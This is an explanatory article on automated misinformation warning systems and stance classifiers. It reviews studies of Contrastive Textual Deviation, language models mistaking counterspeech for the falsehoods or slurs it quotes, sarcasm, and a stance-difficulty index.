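|---|---|---|
| Amplified the claim | 1,198 | 20.1% |
| Reported it without comment | 922 | 24.1% |
| Discussed its details | 646 | 12.8% |
| Questioned or debunked it | 122 | 3.3% |
| Asked about it | 84 | 26.2% |
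| Was irrelevant | 59 | 1.7% |
| Satirised it | 15 | 0% |

Lambretta does not distinguish between these categories. Because posts about a false claim often debunk or mock it, Paudel and colleagues left the final decision about labelling to human moderators. Twitter seems to have taken stance into account by then, since it labelled a much smaller share of debunking tweets than of amplifying ones. The researchers suggest that people may have made these labelling decisions. But Twitter also labelled about a quarter of the tweets that only asked about a claim.

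### Contrastive Textual Deviation

A stance classifier could take over some of the moderators' work, but a conventional one needs labelled examples for each new claim. Paudel and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Reddit posts about one argument used by climate sceptics, that Antarctica is gaining ice. Its F-score was 0.828 on other posts about that argument, but only 0.429 on posts about whether urban heat exaggerates global warming and 0.551 on posts about cosmic rays. New false claims appear constantly, so a platform that relied on such models would often still be collecting training data while a claim spread.

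Their alternative, Contrastive Textual Deviation (CTD), compares each post with a statement that experts or fact-checkers have confirmed. For every false claim, a moderator writes three sentences, which together form a triplet. This is the triplet for the claim that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cures Covid-19:

| Part of the triplet | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Consensus statement | "No clinical studies have confirmed hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19" |
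| Refuting example | "Another study has confirmed hydroxychloroquine to be effective in the treatment of COVID-19" |
| Supporting example | "It is not medically proven that Hydroxychloroquine (HCQ) can treat COVID-19" |

The names can be confusing because they describe a post's stance towards the consensus statement. A post that spreads the false claim refutes the consensus, and one that debunks the claim supports the consensus.

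The prompt begins with an instruction for a language model to classify a statement as supporting or refuting the consensus statement. It then gives the refuting example, labeled "Refutes", and the supporting example, labeled "Supports". It ends with the post and a blank for the model's answer.

An invented post reads, "Weeks of hydroxychloroquine hype and still not one decent trial behind it." The correct answer is "Supports", so the platform leaves the post alone. Another invented post reads, "Doctors have proved hydroxychloroquine works, so why is the news hiding it?" The correct answer is "Refutes", so the post becomes a candidate for a warning.

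The wording of the consensus statement affects which posts contradict it. The post "Hydroxychloroquine cured my uncle overnight" spreads the false claim but does not strictly contradict a statement about clinical studies, so a moderator who expects many personal stories might choose a broader statement.

Each part of the triplet seems to help. On Reddit posts about the three climate arguments, the full prompt had an average F-score of 0.836, compared with 0.795 without the two examples and 0.771 without the consensus statement.

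Those results came from FLAN-T5, an open language model from Google, without any extra training. Paudel and colleagues then fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a particular task) on PERSPECTRUM, which contains 907 claims from online debates and 5,095 arguments for and against them. The debate claim takes the place of the consensus statement, and the arguments serve as the supporting and refuting examples.

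One debate claim, that all countries should have the right to pursue a nuclear defence, has 13 supporting and 22 opposing arguments, which the researchers could combine into 9,438 triplets. The whole collection yields more than 3.3 million triplets, and they trained the model on about 36,000 of them. To limit computation, they adjusted only 18.8 million added parameters and left the model's original 11 billion unchanged.

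The debates were not about fact-checking or misinformation. The researchers wanted the model to learn how a text departs from a given statement on any topic, so it would not rely on words associated with one side of a particular dispute.

The table compares the F-scores with those of BERT, which the researchers trained for each test.

| Test data | BERT | CTD, prompt only | CTD, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
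| Three climate arguments (Reddit) | 0.786 | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| Hydroxychloroquine (Twitter) | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.904 |
| 190 fact-checked claims (Twitter) | 0.731 | 0.773 | 0.848 |

On the hydroxychloroquine tweets, fine-tuned CTD did no better than BERT in practice. But BERT was trained on thousands of labelled tweets about the drug, while CTD used only the triplet. CTD is therefore most useful for new claims and for claims with few labelled posts.

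Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the model.

| Parameters | F-score | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 0.492 | 0.008 |
| 250 million | 0.555 | 0.012 |
| 780 million | 0.589 | 0.018 |
| 3 billion | 0.811 | 0.043 |
| 11 billion | 0.874 | 0.078 |

The three smallest models did little better than guessing between two labels. Most of the improvement came between 780 million and 3 billion parameters. If the runtimes are per post, the largest model would take a little over two hours to classify all 101,353 tweets that Lambretta retrieved. FLAN-T5 dates from 2022, and a current model would probably do better with the same prompt.

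### Testing the system on election claims

Paudel and colleagues tested the combined system on three false claims about the 2020 election: that turnout in Wisconsin exceeded 90%, that officials in Georgia counted illegal ballots from suitcases, and that dead people voted in Michigan. The test used 582 tweets that Lambretta had retrieved, of which 454 spread one of the claims and 128 debunked one. Lambretta alone flags all 582, so in this test it misses no tweet that spreads a claim but wrongly flags every debunking. CTD removes the flag from any tweet that it classifies as supporting the fact-check.

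| Claim | False detection rate, Lambretta alone | False detection rate, with CTD | False negative rate, with CTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia suitcases | 21.9% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Dead voters in Michigan | 20.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Wisconsin turnout | 19.5% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Average | about 20% | 2.1% | about 1.8% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss, but the average false detection rate of 2.1% understates how often the system flags debunkings. For Michigan, the test had 161 tweets that spread the claim and only 41 that debunked it. With so many correct flags, even a false detection rate of 4.8% means the system wrongly flagged about eight debunkings, or one in five. Over all three claims, it flagged about ten of the 128 debunkings, a false positive rate of roughly 8%. If only one in ten retrieved posts spread the claim, the same error rates would make about four in ten flags wrong.

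The sample is also small. The perfect result for Wisconsin is based on only 32 debunkings. A system that wrongly flagged as many as 9% of such tweets would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 32 right. All the tweets came from one platform and were about one election.

These three claims may also have attracted more debunking than usual. In the earlier sample of 1,500 tweets, at most 9% debunked or satirised a claim, compared with 22% of the tweets in this test. If the lower figure is typical, CTD would have fewer mistakes to correct.

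The false negative rate of 1.8% does not count posts that Lambretta never retrieves. If its search misses 18.8% of the posts that spread a claim and CTD then wrongly clears 1.8% of the rest, about 20% of the posts get no warning. The search accounts for nearly all of these, and a better stance classifier would not catch them.

CTD also needs a fact-check before it can start. The Lambretta study cites research showing that fact-checks appear 10 to 20 hours after a false story. For claims not yet checked, Paudel and colleagues suggest using high-quality statements written by the public or running Lambretta without the stance stage. Without that stage, contextual false positives return during the hours when a new rumour may be spreading fastest.

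The model also has no category for questions, since it can output only "Supports" or "Refutes". In one tweet in the Lambretta sample, a user asked whether anyone could explain an absentee ballot from a 120-year-old voter. A sincere question of this kind takes neither side, but the system still has to flag it or leave it alone. Paudel and colleagues argue that a warning system does not need finer categories, because its purpose is to label posts that spread a claim. But their instructions for labelling the climate posts, which they adapted for the election tweets, left out questions and neutral posts. The published error rates therefore give little idea of how often the system would flag sincere questions.

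Most of the remaining errors involved sarcastic or satirical posts, but it is unclear which way CTD erred. The researchers write that it often misclassified such posts as "refuting the claim". If this means that CTD classified them as debunkings, sarcastic posts that spread a false claim escaped the warning. But elsewhere the paper uses "refute the claim" for posts that spread false information, because such posts contradict the consensus. In that case, CTD flagged posts that made fun of the claim. A platform would need to know which error is more common.

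### What a mistaken warning does

Twitter continued to make such mistakes after the 5G incident. GigaLaw's *Twitter Mistakenly Labeled Factual Information About Covid-19 as False* describes one week in August 2022 when Twitter flagged dozens of accurate tweets as misinformation. The company also suspended some doctors, scientists and patient advocates who had warned about the disease. It later restored the accounts and removed many of the labels.

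Removing a mistaken label may not undo the damage. Emily Vraga, a misinformation researcher at the University of Minnesota, said in an article carried by Technology Times that people are less likely to believe accurate information once it has been labelled false, even after they learn it is true. A scientist quoted in the same article said that a label on a research study "invalidates everything we're saying". If so, a mistake about one tweet can also hurt the author's credibility on other subjects.

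A mistaken label may also reduce an author's audience, though the evidence is mixed. Twitter reported that warning labels in late 2021 reduced replies by 13%, retweets by 10% and likes by 15%. If mistaken labels had the same effect, a correction that would have had 1,000 retweets would get about 900. But the Lambretta paper also cites research on Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election that found no statistically significant effect of labels on their spread. Neither result is specifically about mistaken labels.

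CNET reported that in 2020 Twitter did not notify people when it labelled their tweets and gave them no way to appeal. They therefore had little chance to limit the harm from a label, and a doctor might have learned of one only from a reader.

Mistakes can also make people trust other warnings less. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNET that a wrong label arguably does more harm than no label, because people come to rely on labels. John Cook, who studies misinformation, told Leskin that putting people on high alert could make them cynical. Another researcher, Wasim Ahmed, thought the 5G labels might draw attention to the theory and that believers could treat them as evidence of something suspicious. Someone who posted a joke about oxygen may have first heard of the theory from the label.

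These were predictions, and nobody had measured how the 5G mistakes affected readers. But they show why over-labelling is not necessarily cautious. Paudel and colleagues add that people who see too many warnings may stop noticing them, including the correct ones.

Labelling too little can also mislead readers. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that labels on some false stories can lead people to believe unlabelled false stories. They call this the implied truth effect. Twitter's inconsistent election labels could have had this effect. A reader who saw two nearly identical tweets, only one of them with a warning, might have concluded that Twitter had checked the other and found it accurate.

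### Misinformation labels in 2026

X and Meta still add context to misleading posts, but they rely more on users than Twitter did in 2020. Twitter stopped enforcing its Covid-19 misinformation policy on 23 November 2022, according to KFF Health News. X still has Community Notes, which publishes a user's note only if people from different political camps find it helpful. Around 10% of notes on X are published, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026).

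Meta now uses Community Notes in the United States, while professionals rate posts in other countries where its fact-checking programme continues. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checkers in Latin America, explains that after professionals rate a post, Meta can add context to it, make it less visible and notify people who shared it.

Meta has said it wants Community Notes to become its standard way of adding context, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta is testing the notes in Latin America, where 14 organisations still take part in the fact-checking programme.

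Meta says its American system has more than 1.4 million contributors and has produced over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July 2026. It also says it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the fact-checking programme. But false claims that professionals check often get no note. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) examined Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. The posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

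Both findings can be true if contributors mostly write about other posts. A Meta spokesperson told Mantzarlis that the programme is newer than X's and needs time to establish itself. A note is probably less likely than a keyword filter's label to appear on a correction, because people write the notes and others must approve them. But far more of the false posts that fact-checkers have identified may carry no warning.

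The Oversight Board (2026) urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. It also warned that notes could contribute to real-world harm in some of the 16 countries in the Latin American tests because of conditions such as large disinformation networks or political violence. CTD depends on fact-checkers too, because its consensus statements usually come from published fact-checks. If Meta ends its fact-checking programme in more countries and fact-checkers publish less as a result, a stance-based warning system will be able to handle fewer claims.

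## Posts that quote a falsehood or slur to oppose it

Twitter put its 5G label on tweets that shared the company's own debunking page. Counterspeech, which answers hateful or false statements, often has to quote them, so it can lead to similar mistakes. Most research on how software handles counterspeech covers models that classify hate speech or misinformation, not stance classifiers. The problem is closely related, because both kinds of model have to determine whether authors endorse the words in their posts.

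### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this distinction to online arguments. In one example, a post about Covid-19 vaccines says, "What we have is an experimental gene therapy." A reply begins, "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." The post uses the phrase to make a claim, and the reply mentions it to reject that claim.

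A reply usually has to repeat some of the original words so readers know what it is answering. In 1,826 pairs of harmful statements and replies, the longest shared run of text averaged 3.44 words. Quotation marks would help show that the writer is quoting a phrase, but people often leave them out online.

A post can mention a false claim and also endorse it, as in "My doctor says the vaccine 'alters your DNA', and I believe her." A system that exempted every mention would exempt this post too, so it also needs to detect the author's stance.

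### The counterspeech experiment

Gligorić and colleagues gave language models two tasks. In the first, they told the model that a text contained language that might be hateful or misinformative, and asked whether the author was using or mentioning that language. In the second, they asked only whether the text was hateful, or whether it was misinformation. A moderation system would normally perform the second task.

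Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation were a mix of real social media posts and texts written by recruited participants. The table shows how often three OpenAI models misclassified the replies.

| Model | Mistook mention for use: hate speech | Mistook mention for use: misinformation | Flagged as hateful | Flagged as misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% | 26.1% |
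| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8% | 8.1% | 11.1% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 23.4% | 8.9% | 10.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo seems better than GPT-4 at recognising mentions, but it had a strong tendency to answer "mention". It labelled about half of the posts that used misinformation as mentions, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.

Older classifiers, tested only on the second task, generally did worse. Perspective, a widely used service that scores toxicity, flagged 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and missed 36.7% of the hateful statements. A model trained to detect fake news flagged 97.9% of the replies that corrected misinformation, so it was useless for distinguishing falsehoods from corrections.

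The hate-speech figures are less certain than the misinformation ones. The published percentages imply that the main test had only about 90 replies to hate speech, so GPT-4's rate of 8.9% represents eight replies.

### Whether one error leads to the other

Gligorić and colleagues compared results on the two tasks reply by reply to find out whether confusing use and mention leads to wrong flags. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the replies for which it had missed the distinction and 4.5% of those for which it had got the distinction right. The rates were 16.0% and 4.2% for misinformation alone, and 12.5% and 6.9% for hate speech, where the difference could easily be due to chance.

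The comparison shows that both mistakes tend to happen on the same replies. The researchers describe this as errors propagating from one task to the other, but GPT-4 did not receive its first answer when it performed the second task. A subtle reply or a controversial topic could have caused both mistakes independently. Mistaking mentions for uses also cannot explain all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors on the second task. It mistook only 8.1% of the debunkings for uses but flagged 22.1% of them, so it must have flagged many that it had correctly identified as mentions.

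The published rates also aren't fully consistent. For misinformation, 16.0% and 4.2% average to the overall 10.2% only if GPT-4 missed the distinction in about half of the replies, but in the first task it missed it in 23.4%. The researchers may have grouped the replies differently for this comparison.

### Teaching the distinction in the prompt

A better test of cause is to teach a model the distinction between use and mention and see whether it wrongly flags fewer posts. Gligorić and colleagues tried three changes to GPT-4's prompt. The first explained the distinction and added that quoting hateful language to oppose it is not hateful. The second gave correctly labeled examples of harmful statements and counterspeech. The third combined the explanation with examples and asked the model to decide, step by step, whether the author was using or mentioning the language before choosing a label.

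| Prompt | Hate-speech replies flagged | Misinformation replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Explanation | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Examples | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Explanation, examples and reasoning | 1.6% | 4.2% |

All three changes helped, which makes it more likely that confusing use with mention causes some of the wrong flags. But the examples alone, without an explanation of the distinction, roughly halved the error rates. GPT-4 may have learned from them that counterspeech is acceptable, without getting better at recognising it.

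The most elaborate prompt also made GPT-4 miss slightly more harmful posts. It caught 77.6% of the hateful statements, down from 80.0%, and 89.6% of the misinformation, down from 92.0%. Whether the prompt is worth using depends on the mix of posts. Suppose a platform examines 100,000 posts, each of which either spreads a false claim or answers one. If 10% spread the claim, the prompt prevents about 5,400 wrong flags and causes about 240 more misses. If 80% spread it, the prompt prevents about 1,200 wrong flags and causes about 1,900 more misses, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong flag does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a miss.

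GPT-3.5 Turbo lost a much larger share of its correct flags. The same prompt reduced its wrong flags on debunkings by 73% and its correct flags on misinformation by 27%.

### Identity terms and the strength of the reply

The risk of a wrong flag also depended on which group the reply defended, as the table shows for seven groups. The last column shows how much of the original hate speech GPT-3.5 Turbo caught, which Gligorić and colleagues report only for that model.

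| Group | Replies flagged, GPT-4 | Replies flagged, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Hate speech caught, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 12.2% | 14.2% | 98.1% |
| People of colour | 9.1% | 9.1% | 72.7% |
| Muslims | 4.8% | 6.8% | 85.5% |
| LGBT+ people | 2.2% | 6.8% | 80.5% |
| Women | 1.2% | 2.4% | 85.7% |
| Migrants | 0.8% | 0.4% | 53.6% |
| Disabled people | 0.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have readily flagged any text about Jewish people, so it caught nearly all the antisemitic statements but also flagged many replies that opposed them. It flagged texts about migrants much less readily. The figures for disabled people suggest that a model can catch most hate speech without flagging so many opposing replies.

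For misinformation, the researchers compared the words in replies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged with those in replies it correctly left alone. Words such as "fake", "lying" and "misleading" were more common in the unflagged replies, and "vaccine", "gene" and "mRNA" in the flagged ones. The researchers concluded that the model made fewer mistakes when a reply strongly rejected the claim. But "wrong" and "misinformation" were also more common in the flagged replies, so a plain rejection did not always help. The word most strongly associated with a wrong flag was "please", which suggests that polite corrections were at particular risk.

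GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of the debunkings that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that did not, though the first figure appears to be based on only about 20 replies. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

These scores are out of date, because GPT-4 is from 2023. Several newer studies use functional tests, sets of short texts that each check one skill, such as understanding negation or recognising quoted hate. The best known of these tests is HateCheck, an English one from 2021.

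*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three small open models on HateCheck. The best of them, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, misclassified 93.75% of the statements that countered hate speech, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four newer models in September 2026. All had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 95%. But one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 (15.6%) of the 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations show that it had identified the quotations. In one case, it wrote that the text "repeats a derogatory phrase" even though the author presented it as a quotation. At least some of its errors therefore came from the rule it applied and not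 from misreading the text. The basic prompt contained no definition of hate speech or instructions for treating quotations, but an operator could easily add both.

The study also casts doubt on comparisons between groups. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the name of the group, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 wrong flags for this group involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. The test includes such slurs only for some groups. The gaps in the 2024 experiment may partly have a similar cause, because its replies also differed between groups. But two of the four models did miss hateful statements about women more often than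 otherwise identical statements about other groups.

For *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In one pair, the first sentence reports calling a woman a slur, and the second says that calling a woman that slur is wrong. They count a pair as correct only if a model labels both sentences correctly. On the 72 pairs that contained slurs, the best simple classifier got 93% of single sentences right but only 82% of pairs. It wrongly flagged none of the counterspeech in these pairs, and its errors were abusive sentences it missed. On the full test, the best simple classifier wrongly flagged about 32% of the counterspeech.

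A leading language model labelled all 416 sentences in the full test correctly. Yadav and Bhardwaj treat this result as an upper limit because the model had helped to create the test and the sentences followed fixed templates. In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) found that models still had trouble with counterspeech in tests covering other languages, namely Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese.

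Ordinary replies are also less clear-cut than test sentences. In *SPOT*, Berriche, Nouri and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 43,305 French Facebook comments on links that users had reported as false. About 10% of the comments challenged the post or interrupted the discussion, often with a short expression of doubt or an ironic remark such as "When pigs fly". One commenter wrote "This is completely absurd!" under a story that identity cards would soon state people's religion. The commenter believed the story and was objecting to the policy, although the comment sounds like a rejection of the story. A smaller model trained on such comments beat prompted language models by more than 10 points on the F-score. Adding information about the post and the page it appeared on raised the trained model's score from 0.75 to 0.78.

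Newer models therefore seem to recognise clear quotations much better than GPT-4 did, though no study has repeated the 2024 experiment on the strongest models of late 2026. Short, informal replies that depend on context are probably still harder for them.

### Harmless comments that quote nothing

Models also flag harmless comments that contain no offensive words. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o comments that people had judged harmless. It flagged a smaller share of the comments without offensive terms than of those with them, but there were so many without them that they accounted for about half of its wrong flags. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, labeled the comment "Yes you are." toxic when it appeared on its own.

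Wang and colleagues suspected that models associate certain topics with toxicity. They prompted three models to describe a hypothetical author and situation for each comment. Politics, debate and conspiracy theories featured more strongly in the situations described for wrongly flagged comments than in those for correctly cleared ones. These descriptions do not necessarily reveal why a model flagged or cleared a comment, so the researchers also added topic cues to the beginning of comments. This changed how often the models flagged them, which shows that topic affects the decision. A person who corrects a conspiracy theory may therefore face a higher risk of a wrong flag, even without quoting it.

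Larger models generally made fewer such mistakes, but GPT-4 Turbo showed stronger topic associations in its remaining errors than the two weaker models did.

Commercial moderation services have similar weaknesses. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services in 2024. The services often relied on group names, such as "black", and flagged too much counterspeech. On a set of short posts, half of them harmless, the false positive rate ranged from 41% for OpenAI's service to 77% for Google's. Perspective flagged 42% of the harmless short posts but only 3.3% of the harmless comments from news sites, which were longer. An operator who tested it only on news comments would therefore greatly underestimate its errors on short posts.

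### Abuse that takes the form of counterspeech

A rule that spares counterspeech can also protect people who abuse it. Gligorić and colleagues raise this objection to their own remedy. They cite research showing that people prefer to challenge posts by their political opponents, and warn that some may use counterspeech to harass those opponents. Others may use a quotation to hide their own views. For example, someone might write, "I'm only quoting what they won't let you read: 'The vaccine alters your DNA.'" Even a quoted slur may hurt people, especially if the author could easily have avoided the word.

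*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) supports the objection with evidence from a related exemption, the one for reclaimed slurs. Reclaimed slurs are a harder case than counterspeech because the poster uses the slur instead of mentioning it, and what matters is who is speaking and to whom. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the instructions of ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, saying that reclaimed language does not break the rules. The model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed slurs, but also by 0.06 for abusive ones. It had become more lenient in general, without getting better at telling the two apart. Its F-score still rose from 0.45 to 0.64, because it had been flagging too many reclaimed slurs.

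Telling a model to make an exception can also cause it to miss hate speech that the exception doesn't cover. Melis and colleagues told Mistral, another small model, that attacks on someone's personality or opinions are offensive but not hate speech. Its error rate fell from 34.8% to 23.3% on misleading but harmless texts, but rose from 20.8% to 29.2% on hate speech with altered spellings, such as digits in place of letters.

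Platforms can limit such abuse by exempting only posts that reject the words they quote. A stance classifier could help separate these posts from bare quotations, which would not qualify. It would still have trouble classifying the invented post about DNA, whose author endorses the claim without saying so. Platforms can also judge harassment separately, since a reply can be right about a vaccine and still threaten the person it answers. TikTok took this approach in its 2023 guidelines, which protected only counterspeech that did not harass anyone.

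Supporters of the exemption can also point out that GPT-4 missed only two or three more harmful posts in every hundred after its prompt was changed. But the harmful posts in that experiment came from existing collections, and the people who wrote them had no reason to disguise them as counterspeech. Once people know about an exemption, some will write posts to exploit it. A platform could test the rule on such posts before relying on it, and could require stronger evidence of opposition when a quoted statement is especially dangerous.

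## Sarcasm and indirect wording

Sarcasm, like quotation, can mislead a classifier about an author's stance. Suppose a false claim that carrot juice cures cancer is circulating, and someone replies, "Wonderful news! I can cancel the oncologist and buy a juicer." Taken literally, the reply welcomes the claim, but the author almost certainly means the opposite. A classifier that misses the sarcasm will label the reply "favor", and the platform will mistakenly put a warning on it.

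A platform can't handle sarcasm by detecting it and reversing the label, because sarcastic posts sometimes mean roughly what they say. Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026), in *StanceEval 2026*, give an example from the Saudi debate about women driving. In the tweet, a user asks who said that cars and driving were women's biggest worry, and says that they need a metro or buses instead. Annotators marked the tweet as sarcastic and against women driving. Its literal wording already suggests opposition, so reversing the label would produce an error.

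### What a reader has to work out

Sarcasm is one form of implicit stance, and readers often have to infer several things at once, which may include the target. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a tweet that begins "It is a waste of electricity and water". Its stance is clear only to someone who knows that "it" means nuclear energy.

Some opponents of electric cars in the StanceEval data wrote about unstable power grids or the price of a new battery without mentioning electric cars. A reader needs background knowledge to connect these complaints to the target.

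Other posts make sense only as part of a conversation. For *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection*, Ding, He and colleagues (2025) collected discussions from Weibo, a Chinese social network. In one, the target was the view that parents should ask their older child before having a second. One user said that a child's opinion didn't matter. Another answered that the parents should just keep having children, ignore the first one, and later make that child look after the rest. The second user was mocking the first and therefore supported asking the child, but the researchers' classifier labelled the reply "against".

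An angry tone can also mislead a classifier. In a discussion of whether parents should check homework, one user called it shameless to give parents a teacher's job. Another replied that it was shameless to have a child and expect teachers to raise it. Both comments sound angry, but the second supports parents checking homework, and the classifier again labelled it "against".

Ding and colleagues sorted 300 of their classifier's errors into four types. The shares add up to more than 100% because one error could have several causes.

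| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The classifier ignored how the users had interacted | 61% |
| It did not understand the target, or lost track of it | 48% |
| It read too much into a few clues | 29% |
| It missed sarcasm | 21% |

Sarcasm was the least common cause of error. The most common was failing to use the earlier messages in the conversation, even though the classifier had them as input. The classifier was weak, with an average F-score of 43.8. Its test set had 2,584 examples, the same number as the Chinese conversations in the test by Li, Ning and colleagues, so the two sets are probably the same. If so, strong models now rarely make the kind of complete reversal that sarcasm causes, because GPT-5.6 seldom confused "favor" with "against" on that set. It is still difficult to distinguish a faint opinion from none at all.

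### An index of difficulty

In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) tried to measure how much a reader has to infer. Their Stance Inference Complexity Index gives each pair of text and target seven scores from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard). The table shows illustrative scores for the juicer reply, with the claim that carrot juice cures cancer as the target.

| Dimension | Question | Score for the juicer reply |
|---|---|---|
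| Target visibility | Does the text name the target? | 4: it mentions neither carrots nor a cure |
| Scope | Is the text mainly about the target? | 2: it describes plans that would follow from the claim |
| Implicitness | Does the author express the stance indirectly? | 4: only through sarcasm |
| Knowledge | Does the reader need background facts? | 2: oncologists treat cancer |
| Context | Does the reader need the conversation? | 3: the post it answers contains the claim |
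| Label ambiguity | Could people reasonably disagree about the label? | 2: a believer might write it sincerely |
| Tone gap | Does the tone differ from the stance? | 4: cheerful words express opposition |

The index combines the average score with the highest one:

SICI = 0.65 × mean / 4 + 0.35 × max / 4

The seven scores for the juicer reply have a mean of 3 and a maximum of 4. The index is therefore 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 1, or about 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. It includes the maximum because one severe difficulty can be enough to make a reader misunderstand a post. A post that scores 4 on one dimension and 0 on the other six still has an index of 0.44.

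Language models, not people, assigned the study's scores. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored all the posts. Two other models scored a sample of 200, and the three agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.771, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They may still make the same errors, since a model that fails to detect a joke may also fail to detect that the post is difficult.

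### From too much "against" to too much "none"

Niu and Zhang compared the index with four models' answers on the 2016 tweet dataset from Mohammad and colleagues. The type of error changed as the posts became harder. On easier posts, GPT-4o-mini typically erred by answering "against" when the author was neutral or in favour. It answered "against" most often, 81.4% of the time, on posts with an index between 0.3 and 0.4. Its accuracy dropped to 42.3% in the next band, from 0.4 to 0.5, where "against" had become unreliable but the model still seldom answered "none". On the hardest posts it mostly answered "none". The table shows the other main bands.

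| Index | Answered "against" | Answered "none" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 61.1% | 1.2% | 85.8% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 61.4% | 1.9% | 71.5% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 70.0% | 16.8% | 57.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 66.8% | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 43.4% | 54.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 23.4% | 75.0% | 37.5% |

The exact percentages need some caution. The published bands contain at least 1,667 posts, although the study describes a test set of 1,249.

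"None" is sometimes the correct label for a hard post. In VAST, the other main test set in the study, 250 of the 288 hardest examples took no position. But among the hardest 2016 tweets, 68 of the 87 that opposed their target were labeled "none". From the label alone, a platform can't tell whether a post takes no position or the classifier missed its position.

GPT-4o, a larger model, was much more accurate in the middle of the scale, at 70.3% between 0.4 and 0.5. But between 0.7 and 0.8 it answered "none" 84.3% of the time, even more often than GPT-4o-mini. Both models are old, and newer ones may have shifted the pattern further or largely removed it.

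The effect of these errors on a platform depends on how the operator words the target. The operator can use a false claim as the target and flag posts in favour of it, or use an accurate statement and flag posts against it, as Contrastive Textual Deviation does with its consensus statements.

| Error | Target is the false claim | Target is an accurate statement |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral post gets "against" | No warning, but a rumour system counts a denial that nobody made | A question or news report gets a warning |
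| A favourable post gets "against" | The false claim gets no warning | A correction gets a warning |
| A post that hints at the false claim gets "none" | The false claim gets no warning | The false claim gets no warning |
| A post that hints at a rejection of the false claim gets "none" | No warning, but a rumour system loses a denial | No warning, but a rumour system loses a denial |
| The classifier takes a sarcastic rejection literally | A joke gets a warning | A joke gets a warning |

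A bias towards "against" therefore causes missed falsehoods under the first wording and wrong warnings under the second. An operator who changes the wording without retesting could turn a lenient classifier into a harsh one. Contrastive Textual Deviation may not share this bias, since it has no neutral label and its developers trained it further, but sarcasm and satire caused most of its remaining errors.

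Niu and Zhang suggest using the index to triage posts by accepting the label on easy ones, checking it on harder ones, and looking for more context or asking a person about the hardest. The index suits groups of posts better than single ones. For posts that take a side, its correlation with correctness was −0.24, so it explained only about 6% of the variation in correctness between posts. Much of its value seems to come from two of the seven dimensions. Accuracy on the 2016 tweets fell from 90.9% when the text named the target to 60.7% when the target was least visible, and from 88.6% to 62.7% as the text moved away from the target. A platform could probably check for those two problems without calculating the full index.

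### Irony and neutral posts in StanceEval 2026

StanceEval 2026, a competition on Arabic tweets, gives more recent evidence. Its thirty teams had no official training examples for the test topics, which were women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. The winning entry on women driving combined answers from six language models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude, and labelled 85.8% of the tweets correctly. A different team won on the other two topics with 92.2%.

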